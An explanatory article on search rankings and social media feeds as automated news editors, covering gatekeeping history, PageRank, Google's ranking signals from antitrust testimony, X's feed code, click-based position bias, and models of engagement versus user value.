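# News Feeds and Search Rankings as Automated Editors: Values, Accountability and Evidence of Effects

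## In what sense does an algorithm edit the news?

Much of the world's news now reaches people through search engines and social media feeds. A search engine returns a list of pages in response to a query. A feed is a recommender system, which selects and ranks posts for a user without a query. Both rely on a ranking algorithm, a program that scores items and puts them in order for a particular user. People tend to read from the top and stop early, so the order largely determines which stories they see. Writers on media and technology have therefore described both as automated editors.

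A newspaper receives far more material each day than it can print. The editor chooses what to print and gives some stories prominence through the front page, a large headline or a photograph. Readers can see which stories were chosen and how prominent they are, but they cannot see what was left out unless they read another paper. An editorial choice is any decision about what to show, how prominently to show it, or what to leave out. Editors also commission reporting, check facts and rewrite copy, which a ranking algorithm does not do.

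Journalism scholars call the person at this point in the process a gatekeeper. The psychologist Kurt Lewin used the word in the 1940s for whoever controlled which foods reached a household's table, and remarked that news passes through gates in much the same way. In 1950 David Manning White, a journalism scholar, applied the idea to a wire editor at a newspaper in the American Midwest, whom he called Mr Gates. At White's request, Mr Gates kept every agency story he rejected for a week and wrote his reason on it. He used about a tenth of the copy. On some of the rejected stories he wrote only that there was no space, and on others that he disliked the subject or its politics.

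Later studies put less emphasis on personal taste and more on routine, such as deadlines, page sizes, what the news agencies sent and what the owner expected. If applying a standing newsroom rule can count as gatekeeping, then selection by an algorithm may count too, even when no person weighs each story.

### From the front page to the feed

Google launched in 1998 with a ranking based on the links between websites, and people who typed the same query got much the same list. Lazer (2015), in *The Rise of the Social Algorithm*, compared that early version to Henry Ford's car, which came only in black. By 2015, Google was adjusting its results to each user's past searches and location. Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, which gathered posts from a user's friends on one page and later added posts from publishers.

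The company has since moved news up and down in that feed several times. In 2014 it gave priority to videos uploaded directly to Facebook by users and publishers, which the policy institute Chatham House says immediately affected the output of news. In January 2018 it announced that the feed would show more posts from family and friends and fewer from publishers and brands. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, presented the change as good for the wellbeing of more than two billion users; GZERO Media (2018) asked in passing who had elected him editor-in-chief. In 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it would increase the volume of news again, and the trade publication Press Gazette reports that Facebook's news audience began growing again after publishers' posts became more prominent. Each change was a decision about prominence that applied to thousands of publishers at once, and none required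 anyone at the company to read a story and turn it down.

The best recent evidence on how many people this affects comes from a survey of about 97,500 people in 48 markets, reported in the *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) from the University of Oxford's Reuters Institute. For the first time, social media and video networks were the most widely used source of news, used by 54% of respondents, compared with 52% for television and 51% for news organisations' own websites and apps. Thirty per cent called them their main source, up from 22% five years earlier, and 12% used nothing else for news. Only 10% of respondents used AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google Gemini for news each week, up from 7% the year before. Among people under 35, the figure was 16%.

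Search changed less in the same survey. Its role as the main gateway to news held steady among older people and fell by three percentage points among under-35s. But traffic from Google's ordinary search results to more than 2,500 sites fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat cited by the Reuters Institute. A common explanation is that people search as much as before but click less, because Google often shows an answer above the links, written by a language model from several sources. Most searches for hard news still bring up no such answer, so this is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

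These percentages measure how people reach the news, not how much algorithms influence what they see. Someone who follows a broadcaster on Facebook and reads its posts there is counted in the 54%, though a human editor at the broadcaster chose those stories first. But most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok told the Reuters Institute that they generally see news there only while they are online for other reasons. Which news items they come across depends heavily on how the platform ranks them.

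### Editor or toolmaker?

The companies long resisted the word "editor". In August 2016 Zuckerberg told an audience in Rome that Facebook was a technology company, not a media company, because it built tools and produced no content. This view has some merit. Users and publishers write the posts, and users decide whom to follow and what to search for. Search results, unlike a front page, answer a user's question. And when a given story appears third, nobody at the company means anything in particular by it.

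Critics replied that somebody still has to choose the scoring rule, and that this choice is an editorial act. *Algorithms make no value judgements*, by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, disputed a journalist's description of one such system as neutral. Developers design the data collection and the learning method, users and sometimes editors supply the inputs, and the biases of all these people affect the result. According to AlgorithmWatch, whether bias is a fault depends on what kind of bias it is, what users assume, and how open the provider is about it.

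In an essay that The New Atlantis quotes with approval, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suggested that software companies claim neutrality to avoid responsibility for their power as gatekeepers while keeping as large an audience as possible. Koene (2016) went further in *Facebook's algorithms give it more editorial responsibility—not less*. When he wrote, Facebook had removed a post containing the famous photograph of a naked girl in the Vietnam War, and critics, most recently the German government, were regularly attacking it for leaving hateful or illegal material up too long. Koene pointed out that the human editors of print publications used to decide what to publish or withdraw.

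By then Facebook had tried running a news product both with editors and without them. Trending Topics was a short list of current subjects displayed beside the feed. Software picked out subjects that many users were posting about. A team of contractors wrote the descriptions and, as Gateway Journalism Review's *Algorithms monitor marketplace of ideas* recounts, added some news by hand to make the list more diverse and inclusive. In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo published claims by former contractors that members of the team had kept conservative stories off the list. Facebook denied any systematic bias. In August it dismissed the team and left the list largely to the software. Almost at once the list carried a false story that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for endorsing Hillary Clinton. Facebook closed the feature in 2018.

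MarTech's *Facebook’s humanless sifting of trending news suggests some AI needs supervision* argued that removing the human editors to eliminate any semblance of bias was the wrong fix. In its view, the software lacked a developed point of view about which stories were important and credible, rather than objectivity. It made a comparison with the New York Times, whose readers trust the paper's perspective when it makes value judgements rather than its neutrality.

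One embarrassing item is little evidence of how accurate either version of Trending was in general. Nor does the affair cleanly compare people with software, since software had proposed the subjects from the start. It does support the critics' narrower point. The list had partly reflected the contractors' judgement of what deserved attention. After they left, it reflected a rule that someone at Facebook had chosen, under which a subject deserved attention if enough people were posting about it, whether or not it was true.

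The dispute depends largely on which part of an editor's job "editing" refers to. Ranking algorithms edit in the sense that they select stories, leave others out and decide how prominent each one is, but they do not read a story and take a view of it. News organisations have become fairly relaxed about using the word in the first sense. Tamar Charney, managing editor of the American public broadcaster's audio app NPR One, calls an algorithm "the modern editorial tool" in Nieman Reports' *The Power of Personalization*. According to the same article, the real difference is that news organisations aim to share true information that they hope is engaging, whereas technology companies aim to help people share engaging information that is, with luck, true.

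Even in the functional sense, calling a ranking algorithm an editor is only a claim about what people see. The claims that the ranking changes what they think and that it is to blame for some harm each need separate evidence. People who call Facebook an editor often move from one claim to the next without that evidence.

### What Mr Gates could do and a ranking cannot

Mr Gates could say why he had turned a story down because he had read it. At a large platform, no person judges each item before it takes its place in a feed, and often nobody has written out the full rule for ranking items. Engineers choose what the system should predict or maximise, and machine learning derives the detailed rule from records of what users clicked, liked or watched. One expert quoted by Pew Research Center (2017) said that even if a company published its source code, an individual would be very unlikely to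 know what decisions the program would make when it ran.

An algorithm that learns from readers' behaviour also gives them a part in the editing, whether or not they want one. Newspaper editors watched their sales, but sales figures arrived slowly and described the readership as a whole. *Democratizing algorithmic news recommenders* (Harambam, Helberger and van Hoboken, 2018) describes news organisations that use algorithms to fit their offerings to ever more specific audience preferences. These systems may also influence their readers. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and colleagues, 2018) argues that the feedback such systems commonly learn from could steer people away from what benefits them.

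Everyone who bought the same edition of a newspaper got the same front page, so critics could cite it as evidence of the editors' choices. Two people's feeds at the same hour, however, may have nothing in common. A user who never sees a story cannot tell whether the ranking placed it too low, her friends did not share it, or nobody wrote it. To find out, an outsider has to audit the system using specially made accounts, data donated by users, or repeated queries.

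### Whose values, and who answers

Value alignment means making an AI system's behaviour fit the values of the people it serves or affects. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's description of misalignment, in which people "perhaps inadvertently, imbue machines with objectives that are imperfectly aligned with our own". An objective here is the quantity that builders set a system to maximise. *Positive AI* (2023) traces the problem to an older one in economics and law, where a principal (such as a client) relies on an agent (such as a lawyer) to pursue the principal's interests.

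Feeds were an early case of the alignment problem because they had a numerical objective and a huge audience years before chatbots did. *Positive AI* cites the ethicist Tristan Harris, who argued that platforms that optimise for attention are misaligned with human wellbeing and dignity. Researchers now apply the term "alignment" directly to feeds, as in the title of *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025).

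It is less clear who the principal is. A feed has users, an owner, advertisers who pay the owner, publishers who depend on the traffic, and a wider public that lives with the results. If a company asks for a system that holds attention and gets one, the system works as the company intended, and better engineering will not resolve the company's conflict with its users. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes a similar complaint about alignment research generally. It argues that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning, that the question of whose values is hardly addressed, and that a narrow technical focus, together with talk of AI as a danger to human survival, helps developers evade accountability. The complaint has some force for feeds, because Harris's charge might describe a system that failed its makers or one that served them well at other people's expense, and the remedies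 differ.

Accountability is a relation between people, or between people and institutions. A company is accountable for a ranking when someone with standing can demand an explanation, judge it, and impose a consequence. Newspapers have a named editor and are subject to the courts, and Tufekci noted that they also have a network of media watchdogs and public editors around them. Fewer of these watchdogs remain, according to Gateway Journalism Review, and the New York Times has abolished its public editor. Still, the arrangement assumes a page that everyone can see and a person who approved it.

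The 2016 *Nature* editorial *More accountability for big data algorithms* called on lawmakers to correct the imbalance between the power of algorithms and their accountability. People usually have no way of knowing what their profiles are based on, or even that the profiles exist. The editorial called for people to have the right to see their data, learn how companies use it to build profiles, and challenge the result. Its examples included recommendation algorithms, because some researchers thought they gave extreme views more exposure and favoured sensational or false news.

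Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) argue in *Machine behaviour* that algorithms need to be studied in the social settings where they operate, but that the people who study them are mostly the people who make them. This creates a problem of evidence for news feeds, because the company that runs a feed often also holds the data that could show whether the feed is at fault.

Researchers disagreed about whether such cases can teach anything about more advanced AI. One community worked on immediate problems such as privacy and algorithmic bias, while another worried about less certain dangers such as broad superhuman capabilities. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called this division a mistake. They argued that the research directions, policies and collaborations people develop on present issues could significantly affect long-term outcomes,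 and that those who work on present issues could use the other community's forecasting and contingency planning. The argument concerned AI in general, but it fits feeds and search engines well, since disputes over their objectives and over who is accountable for them began while more capable systems were still a forecast.

Chatbots make editorial choices about news harder for readers to check. *AI's got news for you*, by the British think tank IPPR, reports that 24% of people use AI to look for information every week and says that AI companies are making "invisible editorial choices" about the public's access to news. A reader can scroll down a ranked list to see what came tenth, but an AI-written answer doesn't list the sources it left out, even if it links to the ones it used.

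## How do search engines and feeds decide what comes first?

Search engines and feeds both have to choose from billions of items for a user who will look at a dozen or so and doesn't want to wait more than a second or two. Both therefore work in stages. A fast, rough step narrows the collection to hundreds or thousands of candidates, a slower step scores each one, and a last step sorts them and applies a few rules. A feed has no query to match items against, so it has to rely on the record of what this user and other users did before.

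### Links as votes

Early search engines ranked pages mostly by how well the words on them matched the words in the query, so anyone could climb the list by repeating a popular word. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the Stanford doctoral students who founded Google, added a measure that a page's owner could not so easily control: links from other people's pages. Their measure, PageRank, counts a link as a vote for the page it leads to, and a vote counts for more when it comes from a page that has itself attracted many votes. The formula is

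PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d · Σ PR(q)/L(q)

where N is the number of pages, the sum runs over every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on page q. The constant d is usually 0.85. One way to read the formula is to picture someone who surfs the web at random. With probability 0.85 she follows one of the links on the page in front of her, and otherwise she jumps to any page at all. PR(p) is the share of her time that she spends on page p in the long run.

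Suppose the whole web has three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Then (1 − d)/N is 0.15/3, or 0.05, and the formula gives three equations:

- PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 · PR(C)
- PR(B) = 0.05 + 0.85 · PR(A)/2
- PR(C) = 0.05 + 0.85 · (PR(A)/2 + PR(B))

Each score depends on the others, so a computer starts from a guess, say one third for each page, and applies the equations repeatedly until the scores stop changing. They settle at about 0.39 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.40 for C. A and B each have one incoming link, but A scores nearly twice as high because C, the top-scoring page, links only to A, while B gets only half of A's vote.

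PageRank measures a page's standing among people who make web pages. It doesn't consider the query or whether the page's content is true. When Page and Brin decided to rank pages with higher standing more prominently, they made a single editorial choice for the whole web.

Google writes in its guide to its ranking systems that PageRank has changed a lot since 1998 but remains one of the core ones. Google engineer HJ Kim described the current version to an expert witness for the company as a signal of a page's distance from "a known good source". The notes of their conversation are public as the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). The version Kim described requires somebody to decide which sources are good, whereas the formula above starts with every page equal.

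### More than a hundred signals

Much of what outsiders can confirm about Google's ranking comes from the antitrust case that the US Department of Justice and a group of states brought in 2020. The case concerned payments that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers, not the fairness of its ranking. But the plaintiffs argued that the payments secured the user data on which good ranking depends, so Google's engineers had to testify about how the ranking works. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), which held that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly, draws on their testimony to describe the ranking at length.

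Google's software crawls trillions of pages, and the company tries to keep spam and other worthless pages out of its index, the database it draws results from. When a query arrives, the system gives a first score to tens of thousands of pages and keeps the top few hundred, according to trial testimony reported in *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*. These scores come from signals, which are numbers that each measure one property of a page, or of a page in relation to a query, such as how often the query's words appear in the text. Nayak, a senior Google engineer, said there were perhaps over a hundred signals.

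Google's main evidence about a page is its text, the links that point to it, and what users do with it, according to an internal slide reproduced in Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits*. Engineers combine such evidence into larger signals, including topicality, which is the page's relevance to the query, and quality, or trustworthiness, which mostly stays the same for a site whatever the query. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), in its later opinion on remedies, compared a top-level signal to the capstone of a pyramid, with simple counts at the base and layers of intermediate signals between.

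Nayak told the same expert witness that a top-level signal is a weighted sum of the logarithms of its raw signals, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). With a logarithm, going from 10 links to 100 adds as much to the score as going from 100 to 1,000, so a page can't reach the top through sheer volume on one measure.

Kim said that engineers had crafted almost every signal by hand. For most signals, Google runs a regression, which fits a curve to data such as page content, clicks and human ratings. Engineers then work out the thresholds at which the signal should begin to matter and level off. Google builds signals this way so that its staff can find and adjust the faulty part when something breaks. Kim also described changes to how signals treat unusual cases after attention from the press or public.

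In one such case, after reports that the query "did the Holocaust occur" brought up a Holocaust denier's page first, Google changed the ranking so that reliable pages came first. Nayak contrasted this with a search for "Michael Jordan". Several people have that name, so varied results help the searcher, but varied results on whether the Holocaust happened help no one. People at Google made that judgement, and it is hard to call it anything but editorial.

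The two calls need some caution as evidence because Google's lawyers took part in both, and the company had a reason to stress how much skilled work by hand goes into the ranking. It was arguing that it shouldn't have to share data with competitors because they could use it to copy years of engineering. The court accepted part of that argument, and the engineers' description fits the trial testimony reasonably well, but a plaintiff's expert might have asked different questions.

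### Clicks as a proxy

Besides links, which reflect the opinions of people who make web pages, Google has data on the behaviour of everyone who searches. It logs which results a user clicks, how long she hovers over others, and whether and how quickly she returns to the results after opening a page. A quick return often means that the page disappointed her.

A signal called Navboost stores these records in what is effectively a giant table, which counts how often users clicked each page for each query, broken down by location and device type. Since 2017, Google has used the most recent 13 months of data, and the District Court found that Bing, its nearest rival, would need more than 17 years to collect as much. Because Navboost relies on past clicks, it works well for common queries but can't help with queries nobody has typed before.

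Eric Lehman's *Unified Click Prediction* (2023) is the frankest discussion of clicks. Lehman was a Google engineer, and his slides, attached to a 2016 email, became public at the trial. He wrote that showing people what they want to click is not the goal of web ranking, and that pursuing it alone would promote clickbait and pornography and push official pages down. But he considered it close to the goal, and Google had trillions of examples to learn from. He proposed that Google predict what users will click, boost those results, and then use quality and relevance to fix the problems this caused. Clicks in this scheme are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. His speaker's note reads, "Wrong thing to do, but really, really good at it." He added that the idea was not radical, because Google had done it for years.

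One of Lehman's examples shows why engineers find the proxy attractive. Click data indicated that Google was ranking pages with "dvm" (Doctor of Veterinary Medicine) in the title too low for queries beginning with "dr". Many people who typed "dr" and a name were looking for a vet. Google's human judgements included only a couple of relevant examples, while the click data included about a million. Overall, Lehman compared roughly a million human ratings with roughly a hundred billion clicks.

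Lehman also noticed that using clicks as a proxy changes a team's work. A team that predicts clicks can test every change against a billion new examples a day and get a definite answer. Deciding whether search has improved is a much vaguer task, and he wrote that the job of balancing "multiple metrics and intangibles" largely passes to someone later in the process.

By 2025, Nayak was saying that Google avoids simply predicting clicks, because they are easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for a good experience. His account conflicts with Lehman's less than it may appear to, since both men describe a system that uses clicks heavily and corrects for them. Outsiders had little chance of learning this at the time. In another set of internal slides, Google told staff to discuss the use of clicks in search only with colleagues who needed to know and would keep quiet about it, and described its own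 public position on the subject as "debatable".

### Human raters

Google also pays people to judge its results. These quality raters follow a long public manual on how to assess a page's quality and how well it meets the need behind a query. In a common exercise, according to Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search*, raters compare two lists of results, one from the current ranking and one from a version under test, and judge which pages are a helpful match. Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines update* (2023) simplified the scale for rating how well results meet users' needs and added guidance on short videos and forum discussions. A later revision added examples for AI-written answers, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*.

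Google tells the public that ratings "don't directly influence ranking". A low rating does not push down the page that received it, but ratings do affect ranking indirectly. The District Court found that RankEmbed, one of Google's main ranking models, learns from search logs and raters' scores, and Kim mentioned ratings among the data to which engineers fit most signals. Raters therefore help shape the rule that ranks every page, including pages no rater has opened. In May 2026, Google's John Mueller said again that the manual is not a guide to ranking. The trade site Search Engine Roundtable (2026) replied that it does describe the pages Google wants to rank well, which seems right.

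The manual is the closest thing search has to a newsroom's style book, since it sets out what Google counts as good. Google summarises the raters' judgements in a quality measure called IS. In 2020 it studied the effect of making results worse by one IS point for about three months. This was a large decline, since removing all of Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point. Global search revenue fell by less than 1%. The court concluded that Google could lower quality considerably without losing much money, although Nayak warned that a larger drop might drive people away much faster. On this evidence, the raters' standard depends more on Google's willingness to uphold it than on pressure from customers.

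### From EdgeRank to prediction

Facebook's News Feed had few public links to count, but it had a record of who interacted with whom. In 2010 Facebook engineers described the ranking at a conference for developers and gave it a name, EdgeRank:

Score = Σ u · w · d

An "edge" was any interaction with an item, such as publishing it, liking it or commenting on it, and the sum ran over all of the item's edges. For each edge, u was the affinity between the viewer and the person who made it, estimated from how often the viewer had interacted with that person. The weight w depended on the type of edge, with a comment worth more than a like. The last term, d, shrank as the edge got older. A close friend's comment from an hour ago would therefore raise a post more than a former colleague's like from last week.

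Facebook soon outgrew the EdgeRank formula. By 2013, Lars Backstrom, one of its engineering managers, estimated that the model had around 100,000 weights. The larger change since then is that modern feeds add up predictions of what the viewer is about to do, whereas EdgeRank added up things other people had already done.

X, formerly Twitter, has published more of its ranking code than any other large platform, so it is the best place to see the steps in ranking a feed. X (2026) describes them in the README, or explanatory file, for the code behind its "For You" feed.

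The system begins by gathering candidates. One component supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another finds posts from other accounts using two neural networks, one that turns the user's history into a list of numbers and one that turns each post into a list of the same length. The system picks the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts, and posts containing muted words. Posts that don't get through this stage can't appear in the feed, however well they would have scored later. This stage gets the least public discussion, although it excludes nearly all the posts the feed leaves out. In 2023, Twitter put the daily total at about 500 million posts, and ByteByteGo's *How does Twitter recommend "For You" Timeline in 1.5 seconds?* gives a figure of about 1,500 candidates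 left for scoring.

For each remaining post, a model estimates the probability that this user will take each of 15 actions. Eleven of them are more or less welcome to the company, among them liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching a video, following the author and simply lingering. The other four are marking the post as not interesting, muting or blocking its author, and reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for unwelcome actions, and adds up the results:

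Final score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

If one author has several high-scoring posts, the system then lowers the scores of the repeats so that a single account does not fill the screen. It also adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It sorts the posts, takes the top of the list, and runs a last check for deleted posts, spam, violence and gore. It also places advertisements among the posts.

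The adjustment for repeated authors is necessary because X's model scores each candidate post independently of the others. This lets the company store scores and reuse them, but it also limits what the model can do. A newspaper editor who has just put two gloomy stories on the front page may look for something lighter, and a model of this design cannot make that kind of choice. Engineers have to add rules afterwards to take account of the feed as a whole.

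### The weight as an editorial decision

Consider two posts and one user, with only two actions to predict. Post A is a photograph from a local festival. Post B is a contentious remark about the mayor. The model's predictions for this user are:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 |

If a like and a reply both have a weight of 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and B scores 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09, so the festival comes first. If a reply has a weight of 10 instead, A scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and B scores 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54, so the mayor comes first. The scores are equal when 0.10 + 0.01w = 0.04 + 0.05w, where w is the reply weight, so the order flips at w = 1.5.

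The same predictions about the same user and posts can produce a different order if the company weights them differently. Even perfect predictions would not settle which post should come first. Somebody at the company has to decide how many likes a reply is worth, and this weight determines what the user sees first. The same weight applies to every post and every user. Facebook changed the weights in its feed in 2018.

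Twitter's weights were far from the tipping point. When the company released its code in March 2023, Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found a list of weights in an explanatory file. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a like was worth half a repost, a reply was worth 27 reposts, and a reply that the author answered was worth 75. With 0.5 for a like and 27 for a reply, post A scores 0.32 and post B scores 1.37. A reply counted as much as 54 likes, so a post that one user in a hundred would reply to could outrank one that half of them would like.

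Engineers often set weights by experiment. They try several values on samples of users and keep the one that does best on some broader measure, such as how often people return to the app. A company can therefore fairly object that nobody decided that arguments about mayors matter more than festivals. But the company chose the measure, and that choice is the editorial decision. This is also a crude way to edit, because a weight on replies rewards thanks and insults at the same rate unless the company builds another model to tell them apart.

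Besides setting the weights, people chose the 15 actions, which don't include learning something or believing something false. They also chose the age at which a post becomes too old to show, which matters a good deal for news.

### What X published and what it kept back

Twitter's 2023 release was unusual and drew a great deal of attention, but it did not allow anyone to reproduce a feed. The NYU centre noted that key parameters, lists of input data and the model's weights were missing or abstracted. The model's weights are the millions of internal values, set automatically in training, that turn a user's history into predictions. They are different from the action weights in the example above, which are a handful of numbers that people choose. Allen had found a list of the action weights, but Twitter withheld the model's weights and the training data, citing the safety and privacy of users.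 A volunteer guide, igorbrigadir's *awesome-twitter-algo*, lists further gaps, including the components for advertisements and those for trust and safety, which deal with harmful or banned material. Anyone who wanted to know whether Twitter was quietly limiting the reach of certain accounts would have especially needed the trust and safety components.

In January 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, promised to publish all the code that determines which posts and advertisements users see, with new releases every month, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The May 15 release goes beyond the 2023 one by including code for placing advertisements and for classifying posts as spam or policy breaches. It also includes a small working model, so a programmer can run the process from beginning to end.

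The small model is a two-layer demonstration and can't show what the full system would put in front of a real person. The published explanation of scoring has a more serious gap. X prints the formula, lists the 15 actions and says which kinds of action count against a post, but doesn't give the weights. Readers can confirm that X uses a weighted sum like the one in the example above, but they can't tell from the explanation whether the reply weight is 1 or 10. The file that Allen found in 2023 was more informative about the weights.

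X also writes that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb from the system. This claim is about the model's inputs. Engineers used to specify which facts about a post or user might matter. People still choose the action weights, the penalty for repeated authors, the adjustment for accounts the user doesn't follow and the age limit for posts.

### Language models as rankers

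X makes its predictions with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model that Musk's company xAI had made public. In a chatbot, a transformer estimates which word is likely to come next in a sequence. In X's feed, it takes a sequence of the user's past actions, such as liking one post and replying to another, along with a candidate post, and estimates how likely the user is to take each of the 15 actions. The model can give more weight to the parts of a long history that are relevant to the candidate, so a user's old replies about football may affect the estimates a lot for a post about football and hardly at all for one about tax.

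The published design of X's feed uses a language model's architecture to predict users' behaviour, and it still ranks posts by a weighted sum of engagement. A separate service analyses what posts contain, sorting them by category and looking for spam and policy violations. News reports sometimes say that "Grok" now ranks the feed, which wrongly suggests that a chatbot reads each post and judges its merits.

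Search companies use language models mainly to match meanings. Someone who types "vacuum cleaner for a small apartment with pets" wants a vacuum cleaner, but a system that counts words might return results about apartments or pets. RankEmbed turns the query and each page into lists of numbers so that similar meanings give similar lists, much as X's retrieval step does with users and posts. Such models can handle queries that nobody has typed before, and they need much less data. The District Court heard that the older signals used up to a trillion examples and the newer ones about a billion. The court wrote in its remedies opinion that RankEmbed brought particular improvement on rare queries, but according to the notes of Nayak's call, it can do poorly on them.

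Google has been more cautious than X about giving such models control. At the trial, Nayak said that the newer systems supply extra signals, which engineers balance against the old ones, and that Google keeps the older systems partly because deep learning is much harder to understand. Kim described an effort to break a language model's score into components that an engineer can inspect. Google uses MUM, one of its large language models, for particular purposes and not for general ranking, according to the company's guide. This caution may not last, as Nayak said in January 2025 that Google was rethinking search from the ground up, with language models in a more prominent role.

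The choice between setting ranking rules by hand and having a model learn them affects accountability as well as performance. If an engineer set a threshold by hand, the company can find out why a page dropped and explain it to a court or a complainant. With a transformer that learned everything from behaviour, the company may only be able to say that people with similar histories tended not to click. X's system is simpler to maintain, but its individual results are harder to explain.

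### Position and feedback

People click the first result partly because it is good and partly because it is first. In 2005 Thorsten Joachims and colleagues at Cornell University separated these causes in a small laboratory study by swapping the top two Google results for some participants without telling them. Participants still tended to click whichever link was on top. This tendency, called position bias, is a problem for any system that learns from clicks.

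Ranking pages by clicks can keep a worse page on top, because users are more likely to look at the first result. Suppose that 90% of users look at the first result and 50% look at the second. The first page appeals to 30% of the people who look at it, and the second, which is better, appeals to 36%. The first gets clicks from 0.90 × 0.30 = 27% of users and the second from 0.50 × 0.36 = 18%. A system that doesn't correct for position will score the worse page 50% higher than the better one and leave it on top, where it will keep getting more clicks.

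Google ran into this problem early. Nayak described a signal that compared how often users saw a link with how often they clicked it. For a query such as "currency conversion", the signal would have reinforced the existing order even if the first page, though reasonable, was no better than the second. An engineer then developed a version that took position into account. The usual method is to divide each page's click rate by the chance that a user looked at it. In the example, this gives 0.27/0.90 = 0.30 and 0.18/0.50 = 0.36, which puts the better page ahead. Companies cannot directly observe how many people looked, but they can estimate it by occasionally swapping results at random for a small share of users, much as Joachims did. Lehman had the same correction in mind when he defined the aim as predicting what users would click "given a fair opportunity".

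Such a division can't help a page that users never saw, because it has no clicks to correct. Lehman mentioned long-standing worries at Google about "grandfathering" and "discoverability", by which he presumably meant that established pages keep places they earned long ago and that new ones struggle to be noticed. The problem is worse for feeds, since most posts are only a few hours old and the system's record of what people like is based mostly on posts that an earlier version of the system showed them. If it rarely shows a certain user local politics, it collects little evidence that she would read any, and keeps predicting that she won't. The only way to find out is to show her some posts that the model predicts she will ignore, and each of those takes the place of a more promising post.

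## Does ranking by engagement give people what they value?

Social media companies can measure engagement, such as whether a user clicked, liked, replied, shared or kept watching, but not whether a post was worth her time. Feeds therefore rank posts by predicted engagement, on the assumption that people engage with what they want. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Ziv Epstein, a researcher at MIT, told Stanford (2026) that platforms are in effect saying "engagement equals values", but that "it's not that simple".

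It is often reasonable to assume that people engage with what they value. Someone who watches every woodworking video to the end probably likes woodworking. But people also slow down to look at a car crash, and they reply to posts that annoy them. A system that maximises engagement serves its users only as far as their behaviour reflects what they value, and the engagement data don't show when it does.

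### One post and four interests

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official about a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments on Facebook, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed for writing it and argued with each other about race. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report by Hagey and Horwitz (2021), describes the internal documents that contain the email.

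Facebook gained from the post because it wanted more comments and sells its users' attention to advertisers. BuzzFeed gained readers, but Peretti complained that its news videos and its articles on self-care and animals struggled to reach an audience, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Some users presumably enjoyed the argument. Others disliked the post, and their complaints helped it spread. The wider public, including people who have never used Facebook, has a stake in how people talk to each other about race, which comment counts don't measure.

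Satisfying one of these parties would not satisfy the rest. A feed could give every user what they would choose on reflection and still leave publishers without traffic. It could also leave the public badly informed if most people, on reflection, chose news that favored their own side.

### The bowl of crisps

A single user can also have conflicting interests. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party guest who has absent-mindedly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, but the host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill it.

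In their model, each user has an impulsive self, which responds only to the item in front of it, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. The reflective self's preferences count as what the user really wants. The company has no interest in profit and tries only to make users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour.

A visit has two phases. In the first, the user reads items that her reflective self wants, and after each one there is a probability q that she still wants more. In the second, she has had enough but may not leave. Each item has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive self, and when it does she goes on to the next without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". If v is the average value of an item she wants, and W is the value of whatever else she could be doing in that time, then on average

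Items read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

She knows roughly how her visits tend to turn out, and she opens the app only if the expected net value is above zero.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9. She wants 10 items on average, and each leaves her 0.5 better off, for a total of 5. Every further item leaves her 1 worse off. The table shows what happens as the company selects more moreish posts.

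| Moreishness (p) | Items read after she has had enough | Items read in all | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

The company sees her visits lengthen from 10 items to 15, and each step looks like an improvement, but her benefit has fallen from 5 to zero. If the company raises p to 0.9, a visit would leave her 4 worse off, so she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to users, often among the heaviest, who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

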